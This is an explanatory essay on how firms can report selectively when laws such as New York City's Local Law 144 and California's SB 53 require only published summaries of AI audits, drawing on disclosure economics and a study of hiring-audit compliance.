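# Strategic disclosure when AI evaluation rules require only a published summary

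## What a summary mandate requires and what it leaves to the firm

A summary mandate legally requires a firm to publish a summary of an audit or evaluation of an AI system, but not the full report or the data behind it. Legislators have imposed such mandates on employers that use hiring software and, more recently, on developers of the most capable AI models. The law specifies some of the summary's contents, and the firm, or an auditor it pays, chooses the rest. A firm discloses strategically when it makes those choices for their effect on readers. It can do this without making a false statement, so a reader who has only the summary often cannot tell.

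New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The law covers software whose scores or recommendations substantially assist or replace human judgment about candidates. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) to publish reports that summarize their risk assessments and any outside evaluations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models, pairs a full report for the regulator with a summary for the public.

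### Evaluations, audits, reports and summaries

An evaluation is any organized test of what an AI system does, such as running a résumé screener on past applications or checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. An audit is an evaluation against criteria set in advance. Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the purposes of an audit include testing for compliance with regulations and checking developers' claims about their own systems. The full report records the method, the data, every result and the auditor's reservations. The published summary is the shorter document that outsiders get.

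Auditors differ in whom they answer to. Cen and Alur distinguish three kinds. Internal auditors belong to the organization. External auditors are hired by the organization under a contract that typically sets the scope. Third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, are not hired by the organization. But Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use "third party" for ostensibly independent parties engaged to conduct an audit, and they note that some people would also use it for a consultant the company pays. Readers therefore cannot tell who paid for an audit just because a summary calls it third-party.

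In New York, the employer or the tool's vendor can hire the auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that a vendor may commission an audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a job with or a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The ordinance does not require anyone to publish the full audit or file it with the city. Job applicants, journalists and researchers see the summary on the employer's website.

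The developer of a frontier model usually runs most of the tests, pays for them and writes both documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then later removed the requirement. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

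### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

New York's summaries report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The men have a ratio of 1 by definition because their rate is the highest. For tools that give scores, New York's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

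American employers and regulators commonly compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guideline *29 CFR § 1607.4* (1978), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not if the rate is above four-fifths. The guideline does not cover a rate of exactly four-fifths, which is the rate for the tool in the example. If one fewer woman had been selected, the ratio would be 0.78, and if one more had been, it would be 0.82.

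This is a rule of thumb, not a legal standard of discrimination. Agencies may find adverse impact in a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and they may disregard a larger gap based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, which means showing that it measures or predicts job performance.

The rule's federal standing weakened in 2026. The Justice Department concluded in a June 9 opinion that the guidelines containing the rule are unlawful, and OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. The statute allowing claims over disparate impact (a practice that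 disadvantages one group without a sufficient business reason) remains in force, according to the same article. New York City wrote the impact ratio into its own rules, so its formula would survive the rescission, but the race and sex categories it uses come from a federal reporting form that the EEOC also proposes to abolish.

A reader who sees only "0.8" can't tell how many people applied. The ratio is 0.8 if 10 men and 10 women apply and five men and four women advance, and also if 1,000 of each apply and 500 men and 400 women advance. In the first case, the gap is one person. In the second, by a chi-squared test (a standard check on whether luck could explain a gap), chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide less than once in 100,000 tries. With 100 of each and the same selection rates, it would do so about 16% of the time. The reader also can't tell how many people the tool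 rejects, because the ratio is still 0.8 if it advances 5 men and 4 women out of 100 each. Nor does the ratio show whether the people who advanced were good at the job, or whether the firm had discouraged some women from applying.

Averages across large groups can also hide differences between subgroups, as in DCWP's sample audit of 2,571 applicants. The ratio is 0.979 for women as a whole but 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women, which is below the four-fifths mark. The lower figure comes from 17 women, of whom 7 advanced, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90. The overall ratio could therefore conceal a real problem, but the subgroup's low ratio could also be due to chance, and nobody can judge either possibility without the counts.

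New York requires the summary to give the date of the audit, the source and an explanation of the data, and, for every category, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The summary must also state how many of the people assessed by the tool are of unknown sex or race. It does not have to cover age or disability, or report how well the tool picks good workers.

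### The choices behind the numbers

Before a firm publishes any figures, it makes several decisions, starting with whether the law covers its system. New York's rules apply when an employer relies solely on an automated tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer that gives equal weight to a résumé score and an interview rating can conclude that it does not need an audit.

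The firm also chooses which version of its software to test. The city's rules require an audit to be no more than a year old, but they don't require a new one after the software is updated. A vendor could retrain its scoring model in March while employers kept posting the results from January.

The choice of data can change the result the most. DCWP lets employers limit the historical data to a region or period and advises that the audit should then explain why. Suppose the 200 applicants in the earlier example applied to two offices. In Manhattan, 30 of 60 men and 29 of 60 women advanced, a ratio of 0.97. In Brooklyn, 20 of 40 men and 11 of 40 women advanced, a ratio of 0.55. An audit of the Manhattan office alone would produce an accurate ratio, but it would look reassuring because it left out Brooklyn.

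Metrics also leave firms room to omit unfavorable results. A tool that places 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women above the median has an impact ratio of 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer might report how often a model succeeds on its first attempt and omit how often it succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

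Readers also need a standard to compare a result with. New York sets no pass mark. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although anti-discrimination law still applies. An employer with 1,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 0.5 and 0.41 could report that it satisfies the four-fifths rule and leave out a significance test that it would fail. Developers of frontier models often set their own standard, called a capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which their own safety rules call for extra safeguards.

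A developer who knows the test can also build a tool to pass it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, observe that courts apply statistical tests after the fact, to decide whether a practice deserves more scrutiny, whereas developers who adopt these tests as fairness metrics use them in advance as targets for the model. If a developer adjusts a tool until its ratio reaches 0.8, the published ratio is good evidence about the groups and data the developer measured, but much weaker evidence about anyone else.

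The firm also chooses the wording. The employer in the original example can write that women advanced at four-fifths the rate of men, or that no group fell below the federal four-fifths mark, and both sentences are true of the same 200 applicants. Finally, the firm has some choice over where to publish the summary. New York requires a clear and conspicuous posting in the employment section of the employer's website but accepts a labelled link, so an employer can send applicants to a page on its vendor's site. The employer may take the summary down six months after it last uses the tool.

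### Selective, misleading and false statements

The two offices illustrate the difference between selective, misleading and false statements. If the employer posts the Manhattan ratio of 0.97 and states that the data come from Manhattan, the statement is selective. It is true, and readers can see that it covers only Manhattan, but they can't see the Brooklyn results. Putting the same table under the heading "Our tool treats men and women alike" would be misleading because, although every number is still accurate, readers will draw a conclusion about the firm's hiring that its own Brooklyn data contradict. Posting 0.97 as the ratio for all 200 applicants would be false.

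An outsider can expose a false figure in the summary using only the hiring records. Showing that a summary is selective in a way that matters requires knowing what the firm left out, which usually takes the full report or an independent source of data.

Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, used a favourable test to claim it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" but did not address the legal and ethical disputes over how it had gathered its images of faces. The company attributed the test method to the American Civil Liberties Union. They also cite HireVue, which sells hiring software and commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, as an example of how a company that controls publication can distort even the work of consultants it has hired. These individual cases do not establish how common the practice is.

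### The case for summaries

The most obvious argument for summaries is that people can read them. A New York applicant who learns that an employer uses a hiring tool can ask for an alternative selection process, though the employer need not provide one. When deciding whether to ask, the applicant will find a one-page table more useful than a technical file of several hundred pages.

Trade secrets are another reason to require only a summary. A full report on a hiring tool might reveal which features of a résumé the vendor's model rewards, and competitors could copy them. CSIS notes that the frontier AI measures it compared allow developers to redact or summarize their published safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they test for and limit severe risks, for this reason. Cen and Alur list the protection of proprietary information alongside security, privacy and limited resources,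 although they are discussing auditors' access rather than public disclosure. Publishing a full report also costs money, because someone has to check it for personal data and confidential material first, and under an annual mandate a small employer would pay for that every year.

For frontier models, the most serious reason to publish only a summary is security. A full report on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might include the prompts that got the most help from it and the points at which its safeguards failed. Publishing these details would save an attacker some of the work of finding them.

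Regulators have reasons for giving firms discretion. DCWP declined to set requirements for test data, meaning audit data that does not come from real use of the tool, because it wanted to allow flexibility while best practices develop in a fast-changing field. There is also a political reason. CSIS found that the state bills with the heaviest demands on AI developers failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law, so the realistic alternative to a summary may sometimes be no disclosure. Legislators also do not necessarily expect summaries to ensure safety on their own. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature states its intent to create more transparency and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

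These are good reasons to keep the public document short, but weaker reasons to let the firm decide what goes into it. A legislature can prescribe the contents item by item, as New York did for its rates and ratios. Disclosing how many tests a firm ran, or how many applicants it left out, would rarely give away a trade secret or help an attacker. Trade secrecy does not rule out independent checks either. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a system and record its outputs without seeing its inner workings. The security argument is harder to answer, because in a test of dangerous abilities, the details a reader would need to check the conclusion are often the ones that would help someone misuse the model. A confidential report to a regulator may then be the only way to share them with anyone outside the firm.

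## Why firms can stay silent about bad results: the economics of disclosure

A firm that leaves a bad result out of its summary risks readers noticing the gap and assuming the worst. Economists have studied this risk since about 1980, mostly between sellers and buyers or companies and investors. They start from unravelling, the argument that if readers treat silence as bad news, every firm except the worst will disclose. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of accounting research, traces the argument to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), among others, and describes it as the basis for nearly all later work on the subject.

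### How silence unravels

Suppose many vendors sell hiring tools, and the quality of the tools is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each vendor knows its tool's quality and can prove it for free, and employers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every vendor stayed silent, employers would expect average quality and pay 0.5 for any tool. Every vendor whose tool is worth more than 0.5 would then earn more by publishing its proof. Employers would realise that the remaining silent vendors' tools are all worth less than 0.5, and would pay only their average, 0.25. Vendors with tools between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, and once they did, the average of the silent group would fall to 0.125. After ten steps, fewer than one vendor in 1,000 would still be silent.

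Employers who understand this reasoning assume the worst of a silent vendor from the start, so vendors publish straight away and nobody has to go through these steps in practice. The same logic applies to vague claims. In a model by Milgrom and Roberts (1986), which Verrecchia restates for company earnings, investors assume earnings are at the lowest level consistent with the manager's claim, and the manager ends up revealing everything. A reader this sceptical who learns that "no group fell below the four-fifths mark" would assume the lowest impact ratio was exactly 0.8.

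If unravelling always worked, a summary mandate would add little, since firms would publish their results anyway. But unravelling works only if publishing is free and readers can trust that what a firm publishes is accurate. Readers must also know that the firm has a result to publish and think badly of the firm if it stays silent, and the firm must care what they think.

Verrecchia points out that it is safer to assume accuracy in audited accounts than in forecasts, because an audit may later corroborate what a manager said. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it. In the cheap-talk models he surveys, a manager who speaks to investors only once never reveals everything, but concern for reputation can lead a manager who reports repeatedly to disclose fully. A summary published without the underlying data falls somewhere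 between an audited account and cheap talk, depending on who else has seen the full report.

### When disclosure is costly

Publishing a result can have costs beyond preparing the document. Verrecchia considers the most compelling to be the cost of revealing proprietary information that competitors could use. In his 1983 model, a firm facing this cost discloses information that raises its market value and withholds information that lowers it, even though investors correctly presume that the withheld information is less favourable.

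Suppose publishing costs each vendor in the earlier example 0.1, and all vendors with quality below some threshold t stay silent. The silent vendors have an average quality of t/2, so employers pay each of them t/2. A vendor at the threshold must be indifferent between silence, which brings in t/2, and publishing, which brings in t − 0.1. Setting these equal gives t = 0.2. A fifth of vendors therefore stay silent, and each receives 0.1. A vendor with quality 0.19 would keep only 0.09 after paying to publish, so it stays silent.

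Employers pay the right price on average, but they can't tell the vendor at 0.19 from the one at 0.01. The threshold is always twice the cost, so if publishing costs 0.5 or more, no vendor publishes. Costs can also explain why firms delay disclosure. Verrecchia notes that proprietary costs fade with time, which gives a firm a reason to hold back even information it will eventually have to release.

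Some argue for summaries because full reports can expose trade secrets or create security risks. When a developer withholds a full report and cites security, it may be protecting the public, hiding a poor result, or both. The more plausible these risks are, the less readers can infer about the results from the developer's silence.

### When readers cannot tell whether evidence exists

Unravelling also fails if readers don't know whether the firm has any evidence, because a firm with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never ran the test. Verrecchia credits this explanation to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988).

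Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that publishing is free, but that each firm has evidence of its quality only with probability p. A firm that has evidence publishes it if the quality is above a threshold t and hides it otherwise. A share 1 − p of all firms are silent because they have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 0.5. A further share p × t are silent because they are hiding something, and their average quality is t/2. Readers who can't distinguish these firms value every silent one at the average of the whole silent group:

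[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A firm exactly at the threshold gains nothing by either publishing or hiding, so this average must equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If half of all firms have evidence (p = 0.5), those that have it hide any quality below 0.41. The threshold falls to 0.24 at p = 0.9 and to 0 at p = 1, where unravelling is complete. Even a 1% chance that a firm has no evidence (p = 0.99) lets firms that have it hide any quality below 0.09.

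At p = 0.9, about 32% of firms are silent, 10% because they have no evidence and 22% because they are hiding it. Readers know that roughly two-thirds of the silent firms are hiding evidence, but they can't tell which ones, so they value each silent firm at 0.24. This helps a firm that hides a quality of 0.05 and hurts the firms without evidence, whose average quality is 0.5. A New York employer that posts no audit may benefit from similar doubt if outsiders can't tell whether it uses a hiring tool.

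A firm that must publish every test result can protect itself by running fewer tests. Verrecchia cites a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite on how a duty to report changes a manager's incentive to gather information. The risk that firms will test less is one reason for a law to require the test as well as the disclosure, as New York's does.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, in *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, build on the models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon to study how precise a firm's measurements should be if managers can withhold them. They show that less precise measurement can reduce withholding. But if the only obstacle to disclosure is doubt about whether the firm has information, imprecision never increases the firm's value and may lower it, because the firm also uses the measurements to make its own decisions.

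In Marinovic and Varas's model (*No news is good news*, 2016), the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads firms to disclose less good news. If investors expect bad news to come out, silence reassures them, so a firm with good news gains less by announcing it. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary.

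### When readers are too trusting

All these models assume that readers draw the correct conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests whether they do in a laboratory game. Senders could disclose or withhold private information, and receivers then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

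The senders seem to have understood this and disclosed strategically. When Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected receivers to do, the senders' answers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

A few trusting readers are enough to stop unravelling before every vendor discloses. In the vendor example, suppose that publishing is free and everyone knows each vendor has evidence. Half of employers reason correctly about silence, while the other half assume a silent vendor's tool is average and value it at 0.5. If vendors care about the average valuation, they will hide any quality below 0.33, because sceptical employers value a silent vendor's tool at 0.17 and trusting ones at 0.5, which averages to 0.33. If only one employer in ten is trusting, vendors still hide any quality below 0.09.

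Readers of AI audits probably get feedback less often than players in the laboratory did. An investor can learn what a company's silences meant by watching its quarterly results, but a job applicant who trusts an employer's silence about its hiring tool may never find out how the tool treated people like them.

Evidence from other markets also suggests that voluntary disclosure is incomplete and that mandates can help. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of nutrition labels in which good products tended to carry voluntary labels and bad ones often did not. Mandatory labels revealed the bad attributes and shifted demand. Restaurants improved their hygiene when cities displayed their grades prominently. Public report cards for healthcare providers changed patients' choices, but they also led to risk selection, in which providers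 favour patients who are likely to improve the providers' scores. Most of this evidence concerns products that are fairly simple to regulate, and AI systems are harder to grade.

### Publishing the best of several results

So far each firm has had one result to publish or hide. A firm that tests an AI system usually has many, and it can publish the best and leave out the others.

Suppose a developer runs a model on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The model's true average score is 70, but individual runs vary around it in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. One run has an expected score of 70. The best of five independent runs has an expected score 1.16 standard deviations above the true average, which is 72.3. The advantage grows with the number of runs, although more and more slowly:

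| Runs | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the true average | Expected published score | True average if the published score is 73.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 | 70.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 | 70.0 |

A reader who knows the number of runs can correct for the selection. If the developer publishes 73.7 and discloses that this was the best of 20 runs, the reader subtracts 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, and estimates the true average at 70. Without the number of runs, the reader can't choose between the estimates in the last column. The published score might come from a model that averages 73.7 and was tested once, or from one that averages 70 and was tested 20 times. A model that averages 70 has about a 3% chance of reaching 73.7 in a single run, but nearly an even chance of reaching it at least once in 20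 runs.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer privately tests several equally good versions of a model, for example on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and publishes only the best. It also applies when an auditor tries ten ways of dividing up the data. The advantage is smaller if the results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75 between runs, it is half as large as with independent runs.

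A developer that ran its test only once would like readers to know, because they would stop discounting its score. But proving that a test took place is much easier than proving that no others did. Readers therefore discount every score as if the developer had run a typical number of tests, which is too harsh on developers that ran one and too lenient on those that ran 50. This gives every developer a reason to run more tests than readers expect. Publishing a complete list of planned tests in advance would help, if someone could check that the developer had not already run others.

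### How much choice to allow

Regulators can respond to selective disclosure by limiting what a firm may choose to disclose. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study someone who can prove some, but not all, of their private information to others. They show that, under certain circumstances, rules that limit this person's choice of what to disclose make disclosures more informative and lead to better economic decisions.

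Suppose a good hiring tool passes any given test 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and a reader initially considers a tool equally likely to be either. The vendor runs ten tests and may publish one result. If it can choose which, it will publish a pass whenever it has one. Even a poor tool fails all ten tests less than 0.1% of the time, so after seeing a pass, the reader still puts the chance that the tool is good at about 50%.

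Now suppose a rule specifies in advance which test the vendor must publish. A pass raises the reader's estimate to 64%, and a failure lowers it to 17%. The vendor still publishes one result, but the reader learns much more from it because the vendor didn't pick it.

The rule helps less when the vendor has fewer tests to choose from. If the vendor runs only two tests and can choose which to publish, a published failure means that the tool failed both, and the reader's estimate falls to 4%. A reader who mainly wants to identify the worst tools might prefer this to a fixed test. This is consistent with Fishman and Hagerty, who find that limits on discretion help only in some circumstances.

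New York's law prescribes the impact ratio as the test but lets the employer decide where to run it.

### When selection can help the reader

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best results from a larger set with the same number of results chosen at random. It shows that selection can help or harm a reader who has to make a decision, depending on the distribution of the data. This result concerns readers who know how many results the firm had to choose from.

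Once such readers have subtracted the expected advantage, they care about how much the best result varies. If the test's random error is normally distributed, the standard deviation of the best of 20 results is 0.53 times that of a single result, because it is rare for all 20 runs to go badly and also rare for any of them to go extremely well. A reader can therefore set a stricter threshold that accepts no more bad products than before and rejects fewer good ones.

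The opposite happens if errors occasionally make a result much too high. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail than normal noise, the best of 20 results has about 26% more spread than a single result. The best result is then often a fluke, and the reader makes worse decisions.

Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition in a 2018 version of the paper. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. When the firm publishes a single result, running more tests always helps the reader if and only if the logarithm of −log F(x) never curves upwards (−log F(x) is log-concave), and always harms the reader if and only if that logarithm never curves downwards (−log F(x) is log-convex). The boundary case is the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values such as floods. With Gumbel noise, choosing the best of n results raises the score by log n without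 changing its spread, so a reader who knows n is no better or worse off.

This benefit is relative to seeing a single random result, and a reader would learn more from seeing all 20. With normal noise, the average of all 20 results has a standard deviation 0.22 times that of one result, which is less than half that of the best of 20. Publishing only results above a cut-off, by contrast, harms the reader in some important cases, including normal noise, even if the reader knows the cut-off.

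Doubt about the number of tests also makes readers worse off, and with Gumbel noise it always leaves them worse off than a random result would. With normal noise, whether they do worse than with a random result depends on what they believed beforehand. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, where the firm is equally likely to have run one test or two, readers often still do better than with a random result, unless they were strongly inclined to accept the product from the start. Even readers who are unaware of any selection can benefit if they were inclined to reject the product. Selection leads them to accept more good products that they would have turned down, and this can outweigh the harm from accepting more bad ones.

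Another argument for letting firms choose which results to publish is that it encourages testing. Suppose a regulator is undecided about a product and would approve it half the time without any evidence. In Di Tillio and colleagues' symmetrical case, honest evidence also leads to approval half the time, so a firm has no reason to pay for a test. If the firm may run two tests and publish the better one, its chance of approval rises above half. It may then decide that testing is worthwhile, which would give the regulator some evidence instead of none. This argument is weaker where the law already requires an audit, because the firm has to pay for testing whether or not it can choose which result to publish.

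### Partial and full disclosure in a simulated AI market

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use incomplete but accurate information about AI systems. They based their experiment on Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for "lemons", or defective goods. In that account, buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones offer a price based on average quality, so sellers of good products leave and average quality falls.

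In the experiment, 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether images of skin showed cancer, whether loan applications should succeed and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many.

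Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was partial disclosure. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well on a test despite poor training data. Participants could therefore rule out any system with a low score, but couldn't be sure that one with a high score was good. In the market with nine lemons, another group saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the one good system with certainty.

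Partial disclosure did not significantly change how often people delegated, but it changed which systems they chose. Compared with seeing names alone, seeing accuracy scores lowered the odds of delegating to a lemon by about 91% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Participants' earnings rose too, though not significantly when nearly all the systems were lemons. They could earn at most 300 coins in each of the three tasks:

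| Lemons among the ten systems | Information shown | Extra coins per task, compared with names alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 36.4 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 23.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 91.4 |

The weak result with nine lemons is unsurprising. Four systems in that market had high accuracy scores, and three of them were lemons. A participant who picked one of the four at random would be right about 34% of the time, whereas the researchers assumed, from earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Participants given the accuracy scores would therefore have done best to work alone, but many kept delegating.

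Under full disclosure, participants made a different mistake by delegating too little. They could see which system was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and lost an average of 147 coins over the experiment as a result. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this. They conclude that enforceable rules requiring a few clear facts may help users more than exhaustive reports. Their results support this for markets where most products are good, but where most are bad, the undisclosed fact about data quality was worth far more than the accuracy score.

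The researchers set the scores and attached them to every system, so the experiment did not test strategic disclosure by sellers. If sellers could choose, those selling the two-thirds of lemons with low accuracy would have a reason to leave the score off. Buyers would then have to treat a missing score as a warning, but many of the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were not sceptical enough to do that.

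## New York City: which employers publish a hiring audit at all

Readers can treat a missing result as a warning only if they know the firm had a result to publish. Job applicants in New York City rarely know this. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to post a summary of its bias audit. But employers decide for themselves whether their software counts. When researchers looked for audits in autumn 2023, they found very few and could not tell how many employers had broken the law.

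### What employers have to do

The duty falls on employers and employment agencies that use a tool, not on the vendor that built it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city has power over employers in its jurisdiction but not over software companies based elsewhere. According to DCWP, the law applies to jobs located at an office in the city at least part of the time and to fully remote jobs associated with such an office. It covers promotion as well as hiring, and any stage at which a tool screens applicants. It does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

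The employer must post the audit summary before it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 complies by posting that result. An employer that uses the tool without posting a summary breaks the law, even if its audit shows a ratio of 0.95.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Employers can put the notice on their website or in the job posting, or send it by mail or email. They must also publish what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long they keep the data.

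Under New York City's ordinance, a first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe roughly $15,000 to $44,000. Failing to give a notice is a further violation. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting. If they are counted per applicant, a posting that attracted 1,000 people could cost the employer $500,000 even at $500 each.

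### How the same software can fall inside or outside the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's tests, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same software can therefore be covered at one employer but not at another.

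Suppose a bank and an insurer lease the same résumé screener, which scores applicants from 1 to 10. The bank weights the software's score at 50%, a recruiter's rating at 25% and a work sample at 25%, so it needs an audit. The insurer weights all three equally and can conclude that it doesn't need one. Yet the software may decide most of the insurer's cases too. If the recruiter and the person marking the work samples give every applicant a 7 or an 8, an applicant whom the software scores three points below a rival can make up at most two points from the other two scores, and so loses.

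The insurer would lose its exemption if it used the score alone to cut 1,000 applicants to 100 before anyone read a résumé, even if people made every later decision.

Employers can also avoid the law through its definition of the technology, which covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work*, an interview study of the people who carry out these audits, that the law does not apply if a manager sets all the weights by hand, even if the manager chose them in order to discriminate.

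Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments DCWP received in the last round of rulemaking. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the draft too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups, which included some of the study's own authors, often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked the city to keep the test, and it did. Several auditors Groves and colleagues later interviewed complained that the law's scope was too open to interpretation, and one said the definition created "huge loopholes".

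The test has some merit, because an audit matters most where software has the most influence, and the exemption gives employers a reason to rely on software less. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this incentive but object that an applicant can encounter the same software at two employers and have the protection of an audit at only one.

### The first count of published audits

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic count in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 students from a Cornell University course to look up 391 employers. A student spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined applicant might. The students recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers discarded false matches. Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask what the students had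 missed, and found two more audits.

| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants privately.

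The 18 audits are about 5% of the sample, and the share among employers in general is probably lower. The researchers took most of the employers from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, but they added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search that summer, which turned up 14 employers with audits. If all 14 were among the 511 employers from which the researchers randomly drew their 391, the sample would include about 11 of them on average. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers in other sectors may use hiring software differently.

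Even trained students struggled to find the documents. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. Employers had put the documents in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy notices and diversity reports. Some apparent notices were just statements that the company did not rely solely on automated tools, which does not exempt it from the law. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

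Of the 26 employers that completed a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit, and the third said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. The law may therefore have changed what some employers do without producing any audits. But the researchers sent the survey to nearly 400 addresses, and employers that felt sure they were exempt may have been the most willing to reply, so the 23 answers are a poor guide to how many employers are exempt.

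### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues could count the employers that had posted an audit, but not the violations. When outsiders find no audit, they can't treat its absence as a violation because they don't know whether the law applied to that employer. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The term describes what the public knows, not whether the employer complied.

The left-hand column below lists the seven explanations that Wright and colleagues give for finding nothing, and the right-hand column applies the city's rules to each:

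| Why outsiders might find nothing | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
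| It has an audit and sends its notice by email or post | Not through the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where applicants do not find them | Possibly, because the posting must be clear and conspicuous |

Outsiders can't tell an employer that doesn't use an AI hiring tool from one that is hiding a bad audit. In Dye's model of disclosure, this uncertainty lets firms withhold bad results.

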